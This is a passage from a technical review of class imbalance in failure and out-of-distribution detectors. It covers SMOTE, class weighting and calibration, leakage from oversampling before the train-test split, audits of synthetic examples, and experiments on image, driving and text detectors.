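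In the same study's real example, models predicted whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. Of the 674 women in the test set, 140 had cancer. Without correction, at a threshold of 0.5, the models found 31% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 4% of the other women, which is about 43 cancers and 21 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to the base rate of 19%, or balancing the training data and keeping 0.5, raised these rates to 69% to 75% and 22% to 26%. Either method gave roughly 100 detected cancers and 120 to 140 false alarms, and the ROC-AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout.

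The two routes differ when someone uses the predicted risk to make a decision. A doctor who refers patients with a risk above 30% implicitly accepts up to seven unnecessary referrals for every three cancers found. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues scored the models by counting the cancers found and subtracting t/(1 − t) for each false alarm, where t is the threshold. At a 30% threshold, each false alarm subtracts 3/7. At thresholds of 30% and above, the models trained on balanced data did worse than referring nobody, because they gave so many healthy women a predicted risk above the threshold. A detector of model failures trained on balanced data would have the same problem if an engineer set its threshold from the relative harm of a missed failure and a false alarm.

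Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the simulations to SVMs, random forests, XGBoost and two ensembles with built-in undersampling. No balancing method gave better average calibration than leaving the models uncorrected. At a base rate of 2%, all the balancing methods they tried improved ranking for SVMs and random forests but worsened it for XGBoost. For logistic regression, undersampling worsened ranking and the other methods made no visible difference. The gain for random forests conflicts with the lack of any ROC-AUC difference in Intharah and colleagues' benchmark, so strong learners may sometimes benefit from balancing.

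One of these scenarios closely resembles the detector problem, with about 36 rare cases in a training set of 1,797. Even the uncorrected models were unreliable there, because although their predicted risks were about right on average, the relation between predicted and actual risk varied greatly from one simulated dataset to the next. Leaving the data alone avoids the systematic overestimate, but it doesn't add information about failures.

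Carriero and colleagues also predicted deaths among 34,098 intensive-care patients, using only 976 of them for training. Every balancing method made the models overestimate risk, and every one worsened the ranking of patients except when the model was an SVM. The random forest trained without balancing ranked patients best.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested whether these findings hold across real clinical problems by retraining a range of models on ten datasets covering more than 600,000 patients, with base rates from about 2% to 35%. Duplication typically lowered ROC-AUC by 0.002 and PR-AUC by about 0.01, while SMOTE typically lowered them by 0.01 and about 0.03. The article's text gives a PR-AUC fall of 0.1 for duplication, but its individual results fit 0.01, so this is probably a misprint. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the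 predicted risk and the outcome, worsened, rising by 0.029 to 0.080 depending on the method.

Some individual losses were much larger. For one model of undiagnosed diabetes, SMOTE reduced the ROC-AUC from 0.84 to 0.73 and more than halved the PR-AUC. The only clear gain came from undersampling the data for a model that predicts low blood sugar in intensive care. Its ROC-AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but its PR-AUC fell from 0.22 to 0.19 and its Brier score rose sevenfold. These changes would help users who can tolerate many false alarms but harm other users.

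SMOTE appeared to improve the Brier score in one case, a model of cardiovascular death, but this case shows little about SMOTE. The score improved from 0.201 to 0.176, yet giving every patient the average risk would have scored about 0.03, because only about 3% of these patients died. The supposedly uncorrected model must already have been overestimating risk badly, perhaps because it was trained with class weights.

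Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature for studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Of the 14 they found, nine reported worse calibration with oversampling, four reported no harm and one had mixed results.

### Tree ensembles and the amount of oversampling

The penalty is often smaller for ensembles of decision trees. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, trained random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets. The main measure was expected calibration error. To calculate it, Liu sorted the predictions into ten bands (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), took the gap between the average prediction and the actual share of rare cases in each band, and averaged the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each band. The means over all datasets and both learners were:

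| Training | Calibration error | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.606 |
| Class weighting | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.609 |
| Random duplication | 0.064 | 0.863 | 0.610 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.612 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.585 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.593 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 | 0.580 |

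SMOTE raised the calibration error by only 0.009 and improved the ranking (ROC-AUC rose from 0.850 to 0.867). Class weighting produced about two thirds of that gain without any synthetic data, and duplication about three quarters. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving the rare class more weight, which can change how a tree divides the data.

Liu also varied the amount of oversampling for gradient boosting, from none to full balance in five steps. Calibration error rose steadily from 0.082 to 0.089, while ROC-AUC went from 0.859 to 0.864 and F1 improved slightly. On a dataset of speech sounds, calibration error almost doubled, from 0.022 to 0.040. Less oversampling therefore limits the increase in calibration error, but the amount made little difference to ranking in this experiment.

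These penalties are surprisingly small compared with the large shifts in logistic regression, probably because fully grown trees keep dividing the training data until most of their final groups contain only one class. Duplicating failures doesn't change the predicted risk in these single-class groups, which stays at 100% for failures and 0% for sound inputs. The same mechanism could explain why random forests stayed well calibrated after duplication in many of Carriero and colleagues' simulations. It is not dependable, though, because the random forest in their intensive-care example overestimated risk after duplication.

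The averages are also weak evidence about rare failures. In four of Liu's five datasets, the rare class made up 24% to 35% of the examples. The fifth, on yeast genes, had 34 rare examples among 2,417, or 1.4%. SMOTE raised the calibration error there from 0.008 to 0.019, above the 0.014 that a model would get by giving every example a risk of zero. On data this imbalanced, the measure mostly reflects the many easy common examples.

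Undersampling raised the error on the yeast data to 0.395. Liu attributed this mainly to the small training set, since discarding common examples until the classes were equal in size left only about 50 examples in total.

### When recalibration works

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's predicted risks to match the observed frequencies. In Liu's experiments, it reduced the calibration error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, well below that of the original model. But Carriero and colleagues found that it often failed to restore calibration. The two results are compatible because the studies used different methods.

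Carriero and colleagues added the same constant to every predicted log-odds. This corrects risks that are too high overall, but not risks that are too extreme, meaning that high risks are too high and low risks are too low. Oversampling with SMOTE often caused both problems. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used the same kind of correction, which removed the overall overestimate but did not change the spread of the predictions, which was often too wide after SMOTE.

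Liu used two more flexible methods. Platt scaling fits both a constant and a slope:

new log-odds = α + β × old log-odds

If β is below 1, the adjusted risks become less extreme. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases, so it can correct different parts of the range by different amounts. Both methods need examples the model did not train on, and Liu set aside 30% of the training data for this.

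Liu also tested the formula that subtracts the shift expected from balancing, which needs no extra data. For gradient boosting after SMOTE, the formula left the calibration error almost unchanged (0.090 before, 0.096 after). On a dataset of personal incomes, it raised the error from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing the distribution of the rare class as well as its frequency. But if the trees' predictions never shifted by the full expected amount, subtracting all of it would also overcorrect. Testing the formula after simple duplication, which does not change the rare class's distribution, would help distinguish the two explanations.

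Liu concludes that SMOTE's gains in ranking typically outweigh its harm to calibration, and that recalibration removes this harm with negligible drawbacks. The table supports each claim separately, but not both together. After Platt scaling, ROC-AUC was 0.848 and PR-AUC 0.593, both lower than for the original model, so the recalibrated model no longer ranked better. Part of the loss came from training on less data. Platt scaling preserves the order of a single model's scores when β is positive, but Liu pooled predictions from several models, each with its own adjustment, which may have changed how predictions from different models ranked against each other.

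Liu also did not recalibrate the model trained on the original data. Gradient boosting was poorly calibrated even without SMOTE, with an error of 0.082 compared with 0.023 for the random forest, so recalibration would probably have improved that model too. Without that comparison, there is no evidence that SMOTE followed by recalibration gives better risk estimates than recalibration alone.

For a detector with 30 known failures, reserving 30% of the data would leave 21 failures for training and nine for fitting the adjustment. Nine failures can support a rough estimate of the constant, and perhaps the slope, but hardly a detailed curve. A very low calibration error would not prove that the adjustment had worked, because a detector that assigned every input a risk equal to the base rate would have zero error without distinguishing failures from sound inputs. If engineers only need to flag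 the highest-scoring inputs, they can leave the scores uncalibrated and keep all 30 failures for training.

### What carries over to OOD detection

These results apply most directly to detectors like SmOOD, which classify a few numerical features and learn from labelled errors. They also suggest that SmOOD's ranking had little room to improve. Under the two-normal model from the case study, its discovery and false-alarm rates imply a ROC-AUC above 0.99 for all three quantities. Elor and Averbuch-Elor excluded 48 datasets from their benchmark because CatBoost already scored that high without balancing, so balancing could improve it very little. With a detector this good, any extra discoveries are more likely to come from a moved threshold than from better detection.

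Evidence is scarcest for the smallest sets of failures, where engineers have the most reason to oversample. Intharah and colleagues could not run SMOTE on four of their datasets because the training sets had five or fewer rare examples, and Elor and Averbuch-Elor dropped three datasets with fewer than eight rare examples.

These benchmarks are less relevant to detectors that work on images, text or a network's internal values. Intharah and colleagues limit their conclusions to tabular classification, and half of the datasets in the papers they reviewed, among those whose size was reported, had nine or fewer features. On the five datasets they tested with at least 100 features, SMOTE beat no resampling in 24 of 30 combinations by G-mean but in only nine by PR-AUC, much as it did on the smaller tables. Deep networks can also be trained on the original data and then have only their final classifier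 retrained on balanced samples, an option that ordinary tabular models lack. Kang and colleagues (2020), cited by Intharah and colleagues, found that this worked better than balancing from the start.

These benchmarks and simulations have a more basic limit. They take their training and test examples from the same source, so they measure whether oversampling helps a model recognise more cases of a kind it has already seen. An OOD detector may also face failures with new causes, as in Wang's particle-physics experiment, where discovery fell to 18% for fault types missing from training. A method that leaves ROC-AUC unchanged on an ordinary test set could still improve or worsen detection of such failures, and the tabular results don't show which.

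Predicted risks also stay accurate only if the mix of inputs stays the same. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector where 1.5% of inputs are failures, then use it in a design search where 20% are, with the same kinds of failure and sound input. An input with a predicted risk of 10% would have a true risk of about 65%, so the engineers would have to recalibrate the detector for the new base rate.

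## Audits: whether synthetic examples resemble unseen real ones

The benchmarks score synthetic examples by how well a classifier performs after training on them. Researchers can also inspect the examples directly, but Intharah and colleagues found that only six of 71 studies did so. Direct inspection is useful because SMOTE labels new points without checking whether the labels are correct.

### Why the usual check is too lenient

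The usual check finds the real example nearest to each synthetic one and passes the synthetic example if that neighbour belongs to the rare class. But the real examples include the synthetic example's parents, the two rare examples that SMOTE interpolated between. The synthetic example therefore passes whenever a parent is its nearest neighbour, even if most of the other real examples around it belong to the common class. An exact copy always passes, because its distance from its parent is zero.

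Hassanat and colleagues prove that collecting more data does not remove this bias, because the distance between parents and the distances to all other examples shrink by the same factor. The proof also implies that the bias is worse with more features. Suppose 1.5% of the examples in some region are failures. The typical distance between a failure and its SMOTE partners is then about (5/0.015)^(1/d) times the distance from a random point to the nearest example of any kind, where d is the number of features. This ratio is about 18 with two features but only 1.8 with ten. The distance from a synthetic point to its nearer parent is on average a quarter of the distance between the parents. The closest real example will therefore usually be that parent with ten features, but an ID input with two, so the check works better with fewer features.

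The same group had already used a stricter check in *Stop Oversampling for Class Imbalance Learning* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and colleagues, 2022). They hid some of the common examples from more than 70 oversampling methods, then included those examples when looking for each synthetic point's nearest neighbour. But the search still included the real rare examples used to generate the synthetic points.

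### Scoring against withheld examples

In July 2026, Hassanat and colleagues published a version that excludes the parents from the comparison. They split each class at random into two halves, generate synthetic points from one half, and find each point's nearest neighbour in the other. They estimate the method's invalidity as the share of synthetic points whose nearest withheld neighbour is a common example, averaged over five random splits.

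A method's validity V is the average of P(rare | x) over its synthetic points x, calculated at the natural base rate, and its invalidity is 1 − V. The estimate approaches the true value as the withheld data grow, because a real example very close to x belongs to the rare class with probability almost equal to P(rare | x).

Even a perfect generator, which drew new examples from the true distribution of the rare class, would have some invalidity if the classes overlapped. If its validity is V*, the invalidity of any other method is

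1 − V = (1 − V*) + (V* − V)

The first term is the floor, which depends only on the data, while the second depends on the method. A method can get below the floor only by avoiding the areas where the classes overlap, and the points it generates then no longer follow the real distribution.

The two-normal example from the theory section has a floor of 79% at its base rate of 1.5%. If the same failures were as common as ID inputs, the floor would be 22%.

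To test the estimate, Hassanat and colleagues hid most of the rare cases in four datasets that had many of them. They ran the oversampling methods on the rest and compared the synthetic points with the hidden real cases. Across 1,040 combinations of method and class ratio, the new estimate differed from the result of this comparison by an average of 0.04 to 0.05, depending on the dataset. The usual check differed by 0.13 to 0.59 and was too low in at least 96% of the combinations for each dataset. The new estimate remained accurate on credit-card data with 150 to 450 legitimate transactions for every fraud.

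This is good evidence that the estimate measures invalidity as Hassanat and colleagues define it, but it does not show whether training on "invalid" points harms a detector.

### Real rare cases fail the test too

The main audit covered 91 methods on six datasets, although some methods produced no usable points on some datasets. Hassanat and colleagues counted a method as valid if its invalidity was below 10%. On the usual check, 30 methods passed for data about diabetes, 19 for heart disease and 14 for deaths after lung surgery. No method passed the new check on any of these three datasets. On the fraud data, 56 of 69 methods passed the usual check and 15 passed the new one.

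They then put real rare cases through the same procedure as if a method had generated them. The table compares these with points made by ordinary SMOTE:

| Dataset | Common cases per rare case | Invalidity of SMOTE, usual check | Invalidity of SMOTE, withheld data | Invalidity of real rare cases, withheld data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest type | 15.3 | 0.0% | 21.5% | 25.1% |
| Severe road accidents | 5.8 | 0.9% | 84.1% | 83.6% |
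| Heart disease | 5.6 | 15.5% | 79.0% | 79.4% |
| Diabetes | 1.9 | 8.2% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Death after lung surgery | 5.7 | 19.7% | 79.5% | 78.9% |
| Credit-card fraud | 102 | 3.6% | 18.3% | 17.6% |

The percentage for SMOTE's points is within four percentage points of that for the real cases on every dataset. The real cases would also fail to meet the 10% limit on all six datasets, so the failure of nearly every method to meet it is weak evidence about whether synthetic examples are realistic. The 15 methods that passed on the fraud data must have placed their points in safer regions than those where real frauds occur.

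Hassanat and colleagues acknowledge that "invalid" means only that a point lies in an area where the common class dominates at the natural base rate, however closely the point resembles a real rare case. An engineer may still want the detector to flag inputs there. If the true risk at some point is 10%, a synthetic failure there counts mostly as invalid, but a 10% chance of a serious failure could easily justify an alarm.

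Comparing a method with the real cases makes the audit more informative than comparing it with a fixed limit. On the fraud data, ADASYN had an invalidity of 41.2%, more than twice that of real frauds. This fits its design, since it generates the most points from rare cases surrounded by common ones. A-SUWO, which clusters the rare class before generating points, scored 0.0% on the usual check but 46.1% on the withheld data.

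Synthetic examples that match the real cases on this measure could still have the wrong distribution. SMOTE points have too little variance, for example, and an average over all points can hide an excess in one area and a shortage in another.

The group also audited SMOTEFUNA, one of its own earlier methods. SMOTEFUNA keeps a candidate only if its nearest real neighbour is rare, so it scores zero on the usual check. On withheld data, its invalidity was 31% for diabetes, 49% for heart disease and 88% for lung surgery. The first two figures are lower than those for real cases in the table, but the comparison is rough because the SMOTEFUNA audit used a different distance measure.

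### Redundant or invalid?

Hassanat and colleagues conclude that synthetic examples are invalid where the classes overlap, which is where a classifier needs help. The examples are valid where the classes are well separated, but a classifier doesn't need them there.

They tested this on simulated data with 20 common examples for each rare one, gradually moving the classes apart. As the classes separated, the invalidity of the synthetic points fell from 79% to 2%, and the F1 of a classifier trained without them rose to 1. Oversampling did not improve on the best simple alternative at any stage. On a real dataset of sensor readings with well-separated classes, SMOTE's points had zero invalidity, but the classifier already had an F1 of 0.984 and SMOTE did not change it.

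On the six datasets of the main audit, Hassanat and colleagues compared oversampling with the simple alternatives of no resampling, class weighting and a tuned threshold. They used logistic regression and two kinds of gradient boosting, for 17 combinations of dataset and classifier. For each combination, they took the oversampling method with the largest F1 gain over the best alternative. None of the 17 gains was statistically significant, and for two combinations even the best oversampling method was significantly worse than the alternative. The lack of significant gains is more convincing because choosing the best of so many methods on the test data should have favoured oversampling.

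However, some of the tests were too small to rule out a useful gain. The largest gain was 0.082 on the lung-surgery data, with a 95% interval from −0.045 to 0.194, but that test set held only about 21 deaths. Results were clearer on the ranking measures. With XGBoost, the median change relative to no resampling was −0.0004 in PR-AUC and zero in ROC-AUC.

The first half of the dilemma is convincing, but the second does not follow from invalidity alone. A perfect generator's examples would be exactly as invalid as the real cases, yet they would greatly help a team with 30 known failures. The team could generate as many new failures as it wanted and correct for the changed base rate afterwards. High invalidity therefore can't be why SMOTE's points are unhelpful. A better explanation, which Hassanat and colleagues also give, is that interpolation only rearranges the information in the known cases.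 This would apply whether or not the classes overlapped.

Intharah and colleagues rate the earlier evidence about invalid synthetic points as limited because it came from one group. The 2026 audit also comes from that group.

### Too few failures to audit

An engineer with 30 known failures would have 15 to generate from and 15 to score against. Hassanat and colleagues tested how the estimate changes when real cases are scored against fewer and fewer withheld ones. With 35 withheld rare cases, the estimate was too high by 0.28 on the diabetes data, where the true floor was 0.49. On a dataset of spam emails, where the classes overlap little and the true floor was only 0.12, it was too high by 0.53. The resulting spam estimate of 0.65 was higher than the true floor for diabetes. The bias disappeared at about 134 withheld cases for diabetes and about 900 for spam.

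These figures may overstate the effect of small numbers. Hassanat and colleagues kept the number of common examples fixed, so having fewer rare examples also meant they made up a smaller share of the data, and the floor rises by definition as that share falls. Splitting 30 failures and 1,970 ID inputs in half would leave the share of failures unchanged.

But halving the data leaves SMOTE with only 15 failures, so it draws longer lines between them than it would with all 30. The audit then scores worse synthetic points than the engineer would use. The result will also be very uncertain, because the audit scores every synthetic point against the same 15 withheld failures.

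Engineers can partly correct for the bias by scoring real failures the same way and looking only at the difference. With 15 withheld failures, this comparison could expose a very poor method but probably couldn't distinguish between two reasonable ones. A large number of features makes the comparison harder. On 100 voice recordings with 589 features each, the correlation between the methods' estimated and true invalidity fell to 0.22, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 in the main test.

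### Generators with outside knowledge

As the theory section noted, Hassanat and colleagues make an exception for generators that add outside information, but a more powerful generator alone is not enough. On the forest data, points from variational autoencoders had an invalidity of 10% to 13%, compared with about 22% for SMOTE. Yet the best classifier trained with any deep generator had an F1 of 0.948, slightly below the 0.950 from class weighting.

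In the aircraft study, engineers could have obtained the outside information from the simulator by creating new designs near known failures and keeping those on which the neural network was badly wrong.

### Oversampling before the split

Oversampling can also make a detector look much better than it is. If an engineer oversamples the whole dataset and then splits it, the training set will contain synthetic failures made from real failures in the test set. The detector is then tested on failures that closely resemble its training examples.

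Suppose the engineer balances 30 failures and 1,970 ID inputs with SMOTE, then sets aside a random 20% for testing. Each synthetic failure has two parents, so the chance that at least one is in the test set is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Each real test failure was the seed for about 65 synthetic ones, of which about 52 go into the training set. The test set will contain around 388 synthetic failures and only six real ones.

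Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020), using 10,000 random points with five features. They labelled 10% of the points as rare at random, so the features could not predict the label. The classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before splitting the data and 0.48 when they applied it afterwards, about the same as without SMOTE.

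They then examined studies that predict preterm birth from the electrical activity of the uterus, using a public dataset of 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended early. Eleven studies had apparently oversampled before splitting the data. Seven of these reported a ROC-AUC, ranging from 0.89 to 0.99, and the other four reported accuracies of 83% to 97%. Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all eleven methods and came close to the published scores only when they oversampled first. When they split the data first, the ROC-AUC fell to between 0.47 and 0.62, so some of the models were no better than guessing.

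Intharah and colleagues report that more than 20 preterm-birth studies were affected. Their count probably includes studies with other flaws, because Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, list 21 of 24 papers on these data as flawed, and only eleven of those had this flaw. The others had, for example, used only part of the data or put segments of the same recording in both the training and test sets.

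Readers can sometimes detect the mistake from the published scores. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) notes that oversampling first also increases the number of examples used for evaluation. The reported scores may then be impossible to obtain from the real number of test cases.

### How much the scores rise

The size of the error depends on the data and the measure. Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, compared oversampling before and after the cross-validation split on 15 datasets of numerical features from medical scans. Oversampling before the split raised the ROC-AUC by up to 0.34. The increase grew with imbalance, by roughly 0.10 for each additional common case per rare case. Discarding common cases before the split raised the ROC-AUC by at most 0.04,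 because discarding creates no copies.

Demircioğlu also points to a thyroid-cancer study that resampled its data before training. Of the 9,738 patients, 212 had cancer that had spread to the lungs. The study reported a ROC-AUC of 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling, and concluded that oversampling worked better. Leakage may account for much of that difference.

Class weighting does not have this problem. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, Roy (2026) trained ten classifiers to predict which of 7,043 telephone customers would leave. When Roy applied SMOTE before the split, about 36% of the synthetic training points came from test customers, the same share as in the calculation above. The average F1 was 0.839 with SMOTE before the split and 0.579 with SMOTE after it. The corresponding averages for class weighting were 0.572 and 0.570.

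Applying SMOTE before the split balances the test set, which raises precision and therefore F1. This accounts for some of the inflation that Roy attributes to the way SMOTE builds its points from test cases. A classifier with a discovery rate of 79% and a false-alarm rate of 26% would have an F1 of 0.63 on the original customers, 26.5% of whom left, and 0.77 on a balanced test set. Logistic regression scored 0.63 and 0.78 in the experiment, so the balanced test set could explain nearly all of its gain. The other classifiers gained more, and the average ROC-AUC also rose, which a change in base rate alone would not cause. Near-copies in the training data probably explain much of the rest.

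In *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, Hayat and Magnier (2025) deliberately made the mistake with credit-card data containing 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions. A simple neural network appeared to find 99.9% of frauds, outperforming many published methods that were more complicated. They suspect several of those published results have the same flaw.

### How common the mistake is

Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of papers applying existing resampling methods to practical problems make the mistake of resampling the whole dataset before splitting it (95% interval 26% to 48%). They read the full text of 110 papers from a random sample, of which 46 resampled before splitting, 41 resampled only the training data and 23 did not say. The estimate is lower than 46 out of 110 because it weights the papers by publication period. The rate showed no clear trend over time, and 13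 of the 39 papers published since 2024 made the mistake.

Demircioğlu found a lower share in medical imaging, where five of 34 papers from 2023 (15%) appeared to have resampled too early. The samples are small and cover different fields, so the two estimates do not necessarily conflict. Neither estimate is specific to OOD detectors, and it is unclear whether the SmOOD study itself resampled too early.

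### The correct order

An engineer can avoid the leak by splitting the data before doing anything that learns from them:

1. Set aside a test set with failures at their natural frequency. Keep related examples together, such as several readings from one machine or several segments of one recording.
2. Divide the remaining data into folds for cross-validation.
3. In each round, use only the training folds to fit any scaling or feature selection, and then oversample those folds.
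4. Train the detector and measure its performance on the untouched fold, which contains only real examples.
5. Use these results to choose the oversampling method, the ratio and the threshold.
6. Oversample all the data outside the test set with the chosen settings, train the final detector, and evaluate it once on the test set.

With 30 failures, a 20% test set and five folds, each round would train on about 19 real failures and validate on about five, so each failure found or missed would change the measured discovery rate by 20 percentage points. Oversampling before the split would make the rate much steadier, but the rate would then mostly measure how well the detector recognises synthetic failures.

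## Experiments with detectors for images, driving and machines

The tabular benchmarks mostly test ordinary classifiers on problems such as diseases and defects. Researchers have run fewer experiments on detectors that check another model or a machine, and the number of failures available for training varies widely among them. One detector for image classifiers learned from many thousands of errors, while a detector for jammed aircraft fasteners had about 50 examples.

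### Learning from a classifier's own mistakes

An image classifier's mistakes can serve as labelled failures, but its correct predictions far outnumber them. Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) studied this imbalance in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, using ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 categories. Their main classifier labelled 83.9% of the validation images correctly, which left about 8,050 errors for a detector to find. The detector was a second network of the same design. It made one pass through the training images, learning to predict whether the classifier was right.

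With ordinary log loss, the detector trusted almost everything and found about two of the 8,050 errors. Luo and colleagues then tried giving errors more weight, as well as two kinds of loss designed to cope with imbalance:

| Training | Discovery rate | False-alarm rate | ROC-AUC | Discovery at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.516 | 7.0% |
| Errors weighted 5 times | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.521 | 6.5% |
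| Errors weighted 10 times | 55.5% | 54.0% | 0.515 | 6.5% |
| Errors weighted 20 times | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.515 | 6.1% |
| Class-balanced focal loss | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.695 | 17.7% |
| Steep slope loss | 38.3% | 12.5% | 0.737 | 19.5% |

Increasing the weight took the detector from flagging almost nothing to flagging almost everything. At every weight, it did about as well as flagging images at random. A weight multiplies every input's odds by the same constant (see the theory section), so a detector that assigns nearly all images the same risk will start flagging them all at about the same weight. Here that happened near a weight of 10, so the detector must have been assigning most images a risk of about 9%.

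The steep slope loss changes the shape of the penalty as well as its size. The detector gives each prediction a score z, which should be high for correct predictions and low for errors. For an error, the penalty is

exp(α⁻z / (1 + |z|)) − exp(−α⁻)

For a correct prediction, the sign of z changes and a second constant, α⁺, replaces α⁻. The published formula has the signs reversed, presumably by mistake. This penalty levels off as a wrong score becomes more extreme, whereas log loss grows without limit. With the chosen values of 3 for α⁻ and 1 for α⁺, the penalty can reach 20.0 for an error but only 2.4 for a correct prediction, so the loss also works as a form of class weighting.

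The steep slope loss improved the ranking. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 19.5% of the errors, compared with 7.0% for log loss. But much of the increase in the main reported discovery rate came from a different effective threshold. At the default threshold, steep slope loss found almost 14 times as many errors as class-balanced focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, but the two found nearly the same number when compared at the same false-alarm rate. Even the better detector was of limited use, since it raised about 5,200 false alarms to find 3,100 errors.

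In this comparison, longer training might have helped log loss too, because a detector that makes only one pass through the data may not have finished learning. Luo and colleagues also give no ImageNet result for the simplest alternative, flagging predictions on which the classifier is unsure. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, this rule had a ROC-AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.922 for the steep slope loss. The published PR-AUC for finding ImageNet errors is also unreliable. It is 0.103, below the no-skill value of 0.161, which is inconsistent with the other results, so the calculation probably ranked the scores in reverse.

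Li, Zheng and Zhang (2021), in *Identifying Incorrect Classifications with Balanced Uncertainty*, had a similar idea. Their detector estimates how much probability the classifier gave to wrong answers, a number close to zero for most images. During training, they multiply each example's squared error by

(1 − share of examples with a similar value)^γ

If γ is 2 and 90% of the examples have values near zero, each of those examples has a weight of 0.01. An example whose value is shared by only 2% of the data has a weight of 0.96.

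On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes, here at a threshold of 0.5) from 65% to 81%. The ROC-AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.884, so nearly all the improvement could have come from moving the threshold. On handwritten digits, balanced accuracy rose slightly while the ROC-AUC fell. The ROC-AUC improved most on CIFAR-10, from 0.856 to 0.891, but an older method that averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off did equally well.

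Li and colleagues also tested the detector on unfamiliar images, partly by measuring its average uncertainty about them. Adding a constant to every score could improve this measure without helping the detector separate unfamiliar images from ordinary ones.

### Painting unusual objects into street scenes

Changing the loss adds no information about failures, but a synthetic example can if it draws on knowledge from outside the training data, as Wang's generic disturbances did in particle physics. The largest recent test of this approach concerns driving. An object detector in a car draws boxes around the kinds of object it knows, such as cars and pedestrians, and treats everything else as background. It may therefore miss a sheep on the road and give no warning.

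Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, added unusual objects to 10,702 street photographs in four steps:

1. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got a list of 90, including penguins, sofas and tyres.
2. An image generator painted these objects over known ones or onto empty road.
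3. A second model, which finds objects from a text description, checked each new object and drew a tight box around it. If the generator had painted another car instead of the requested penguin, they restored the original image.
4. They trained the object detector with one extra class for all the unusual objects.

The result was 15,604 synthetic outliers, 16% of all labelled objects. The tests used real photographs with real unusual objects. A detector can draw a box anywhere, so there is no fixed number of sound inputs from which to calculate a false-alarm rate. The study counts false detections instead:

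| Test set | Unusual objects | Found without outliers | False detections | Found with outliers | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 | 144 | 474 | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 | 6,772 | 419 | 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 | 3,932 | 1,245 | 2,565 |

On LostAndFound, the detector trained with outliers found more than twice as many objects and made fewer false detections, which lowering the threshold alone could not do. On RoadObstacle, it found over three times as many objects at the same precision of about 50%. On RoadAnomaly, it found 26 fewer objects but made 5,550 fewer false detections.

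Ilyas and colleagues also tested VOS, which generates outliers without outside knowledge by sampling unlikely combinations of the network's internal values for known objects. VOS found only 16 of the 557 objects on RoadObstacle, partly because it can only reclassify boxes that the original detector draws. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of outside knowledge.

In the study, training with a quarter of the outliers, about 3% of the labelled objects, provided more than 90% of the gain in average precision from using all of them on every test set. Average precision is a version of PR-AUC that also requires accurate boxes. With no outliers, it was 12.0% on RoadObstacle, 2.4% on RoadAnomaly and 5.2% on LostAndFound. With a quarter of the outliers, it was 46.4%, 26.1% and 29.9%, and with all of them 48.7%, 26.0% and 32.2%. Adding the remaining outliers lowered average precision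 on ordinary objects from 40.0% to 38.7%, so there was little reason to make unusual objects nearly as numerous as usual ones.

Correct labels mattered much more than the number of outliers. When Ilyas and colleagues skipped the step that tightens the boxes, average precision on RoadObstacle fell from 46.9% to 1.3%. In another test, removing 2,741 painted objects from the images lowered average precision on RoadAnomaly only from 26.0% to 25.8%. Leaving those objects in without labels, which taught the detector to treat them as background, lowered it to 20.0%, so a wrongly labelled synthetic example can be worse than none.

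The reported scores may be slightly optimistic, because Ilyas and colleagues compared training settings by their results on the same test sets.

### Training with no failures, or only a few

A detector can also learn from ordinary data alone. It then has no bias towards the failures engineers know about, but it may miss errors on inputs that look ordinary. AP-OOD, the text detector from Hofmann and colleagues, can train with or without outliers, which allows a direct comparison of the two approaches.

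A language model represents each piece of a text, called a token, as a list of numbers. Older detectors average these lists over the whole text, which can hide what is unusual. For example, if ordinary texts have one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while unusual texts have one at (1, −1) and one at (−1, 1), both kinds average to (0, 0). AP-OOD learns several weighted averages that emphasise particular tokens, and measures how far each average is from its typical value. If outliers are available, training also increases the distances for those outliers.

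Hofmann and colleagues trained the AP-OOD detector for a model that summarises BBC news, using 100,000 ordinary articles and up to 10,000 general web texts as outliers. They tested it on other news sources, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it found an average of 95.3% of the unfamiliar texts when trained without outliers and 99.9% when trained with 10,000. Discovery rose from 87.1% to nearly 100% for CNN and Daily Mail articles, the most difficult group. On Reddit posts and dialogues, most of the methods they compared were already almost perfect with eight outliers. A simple classifier trained on the same 10,000 outliers found 99.0% on average, so most of the benefit did not depend on AP-OOD's design.

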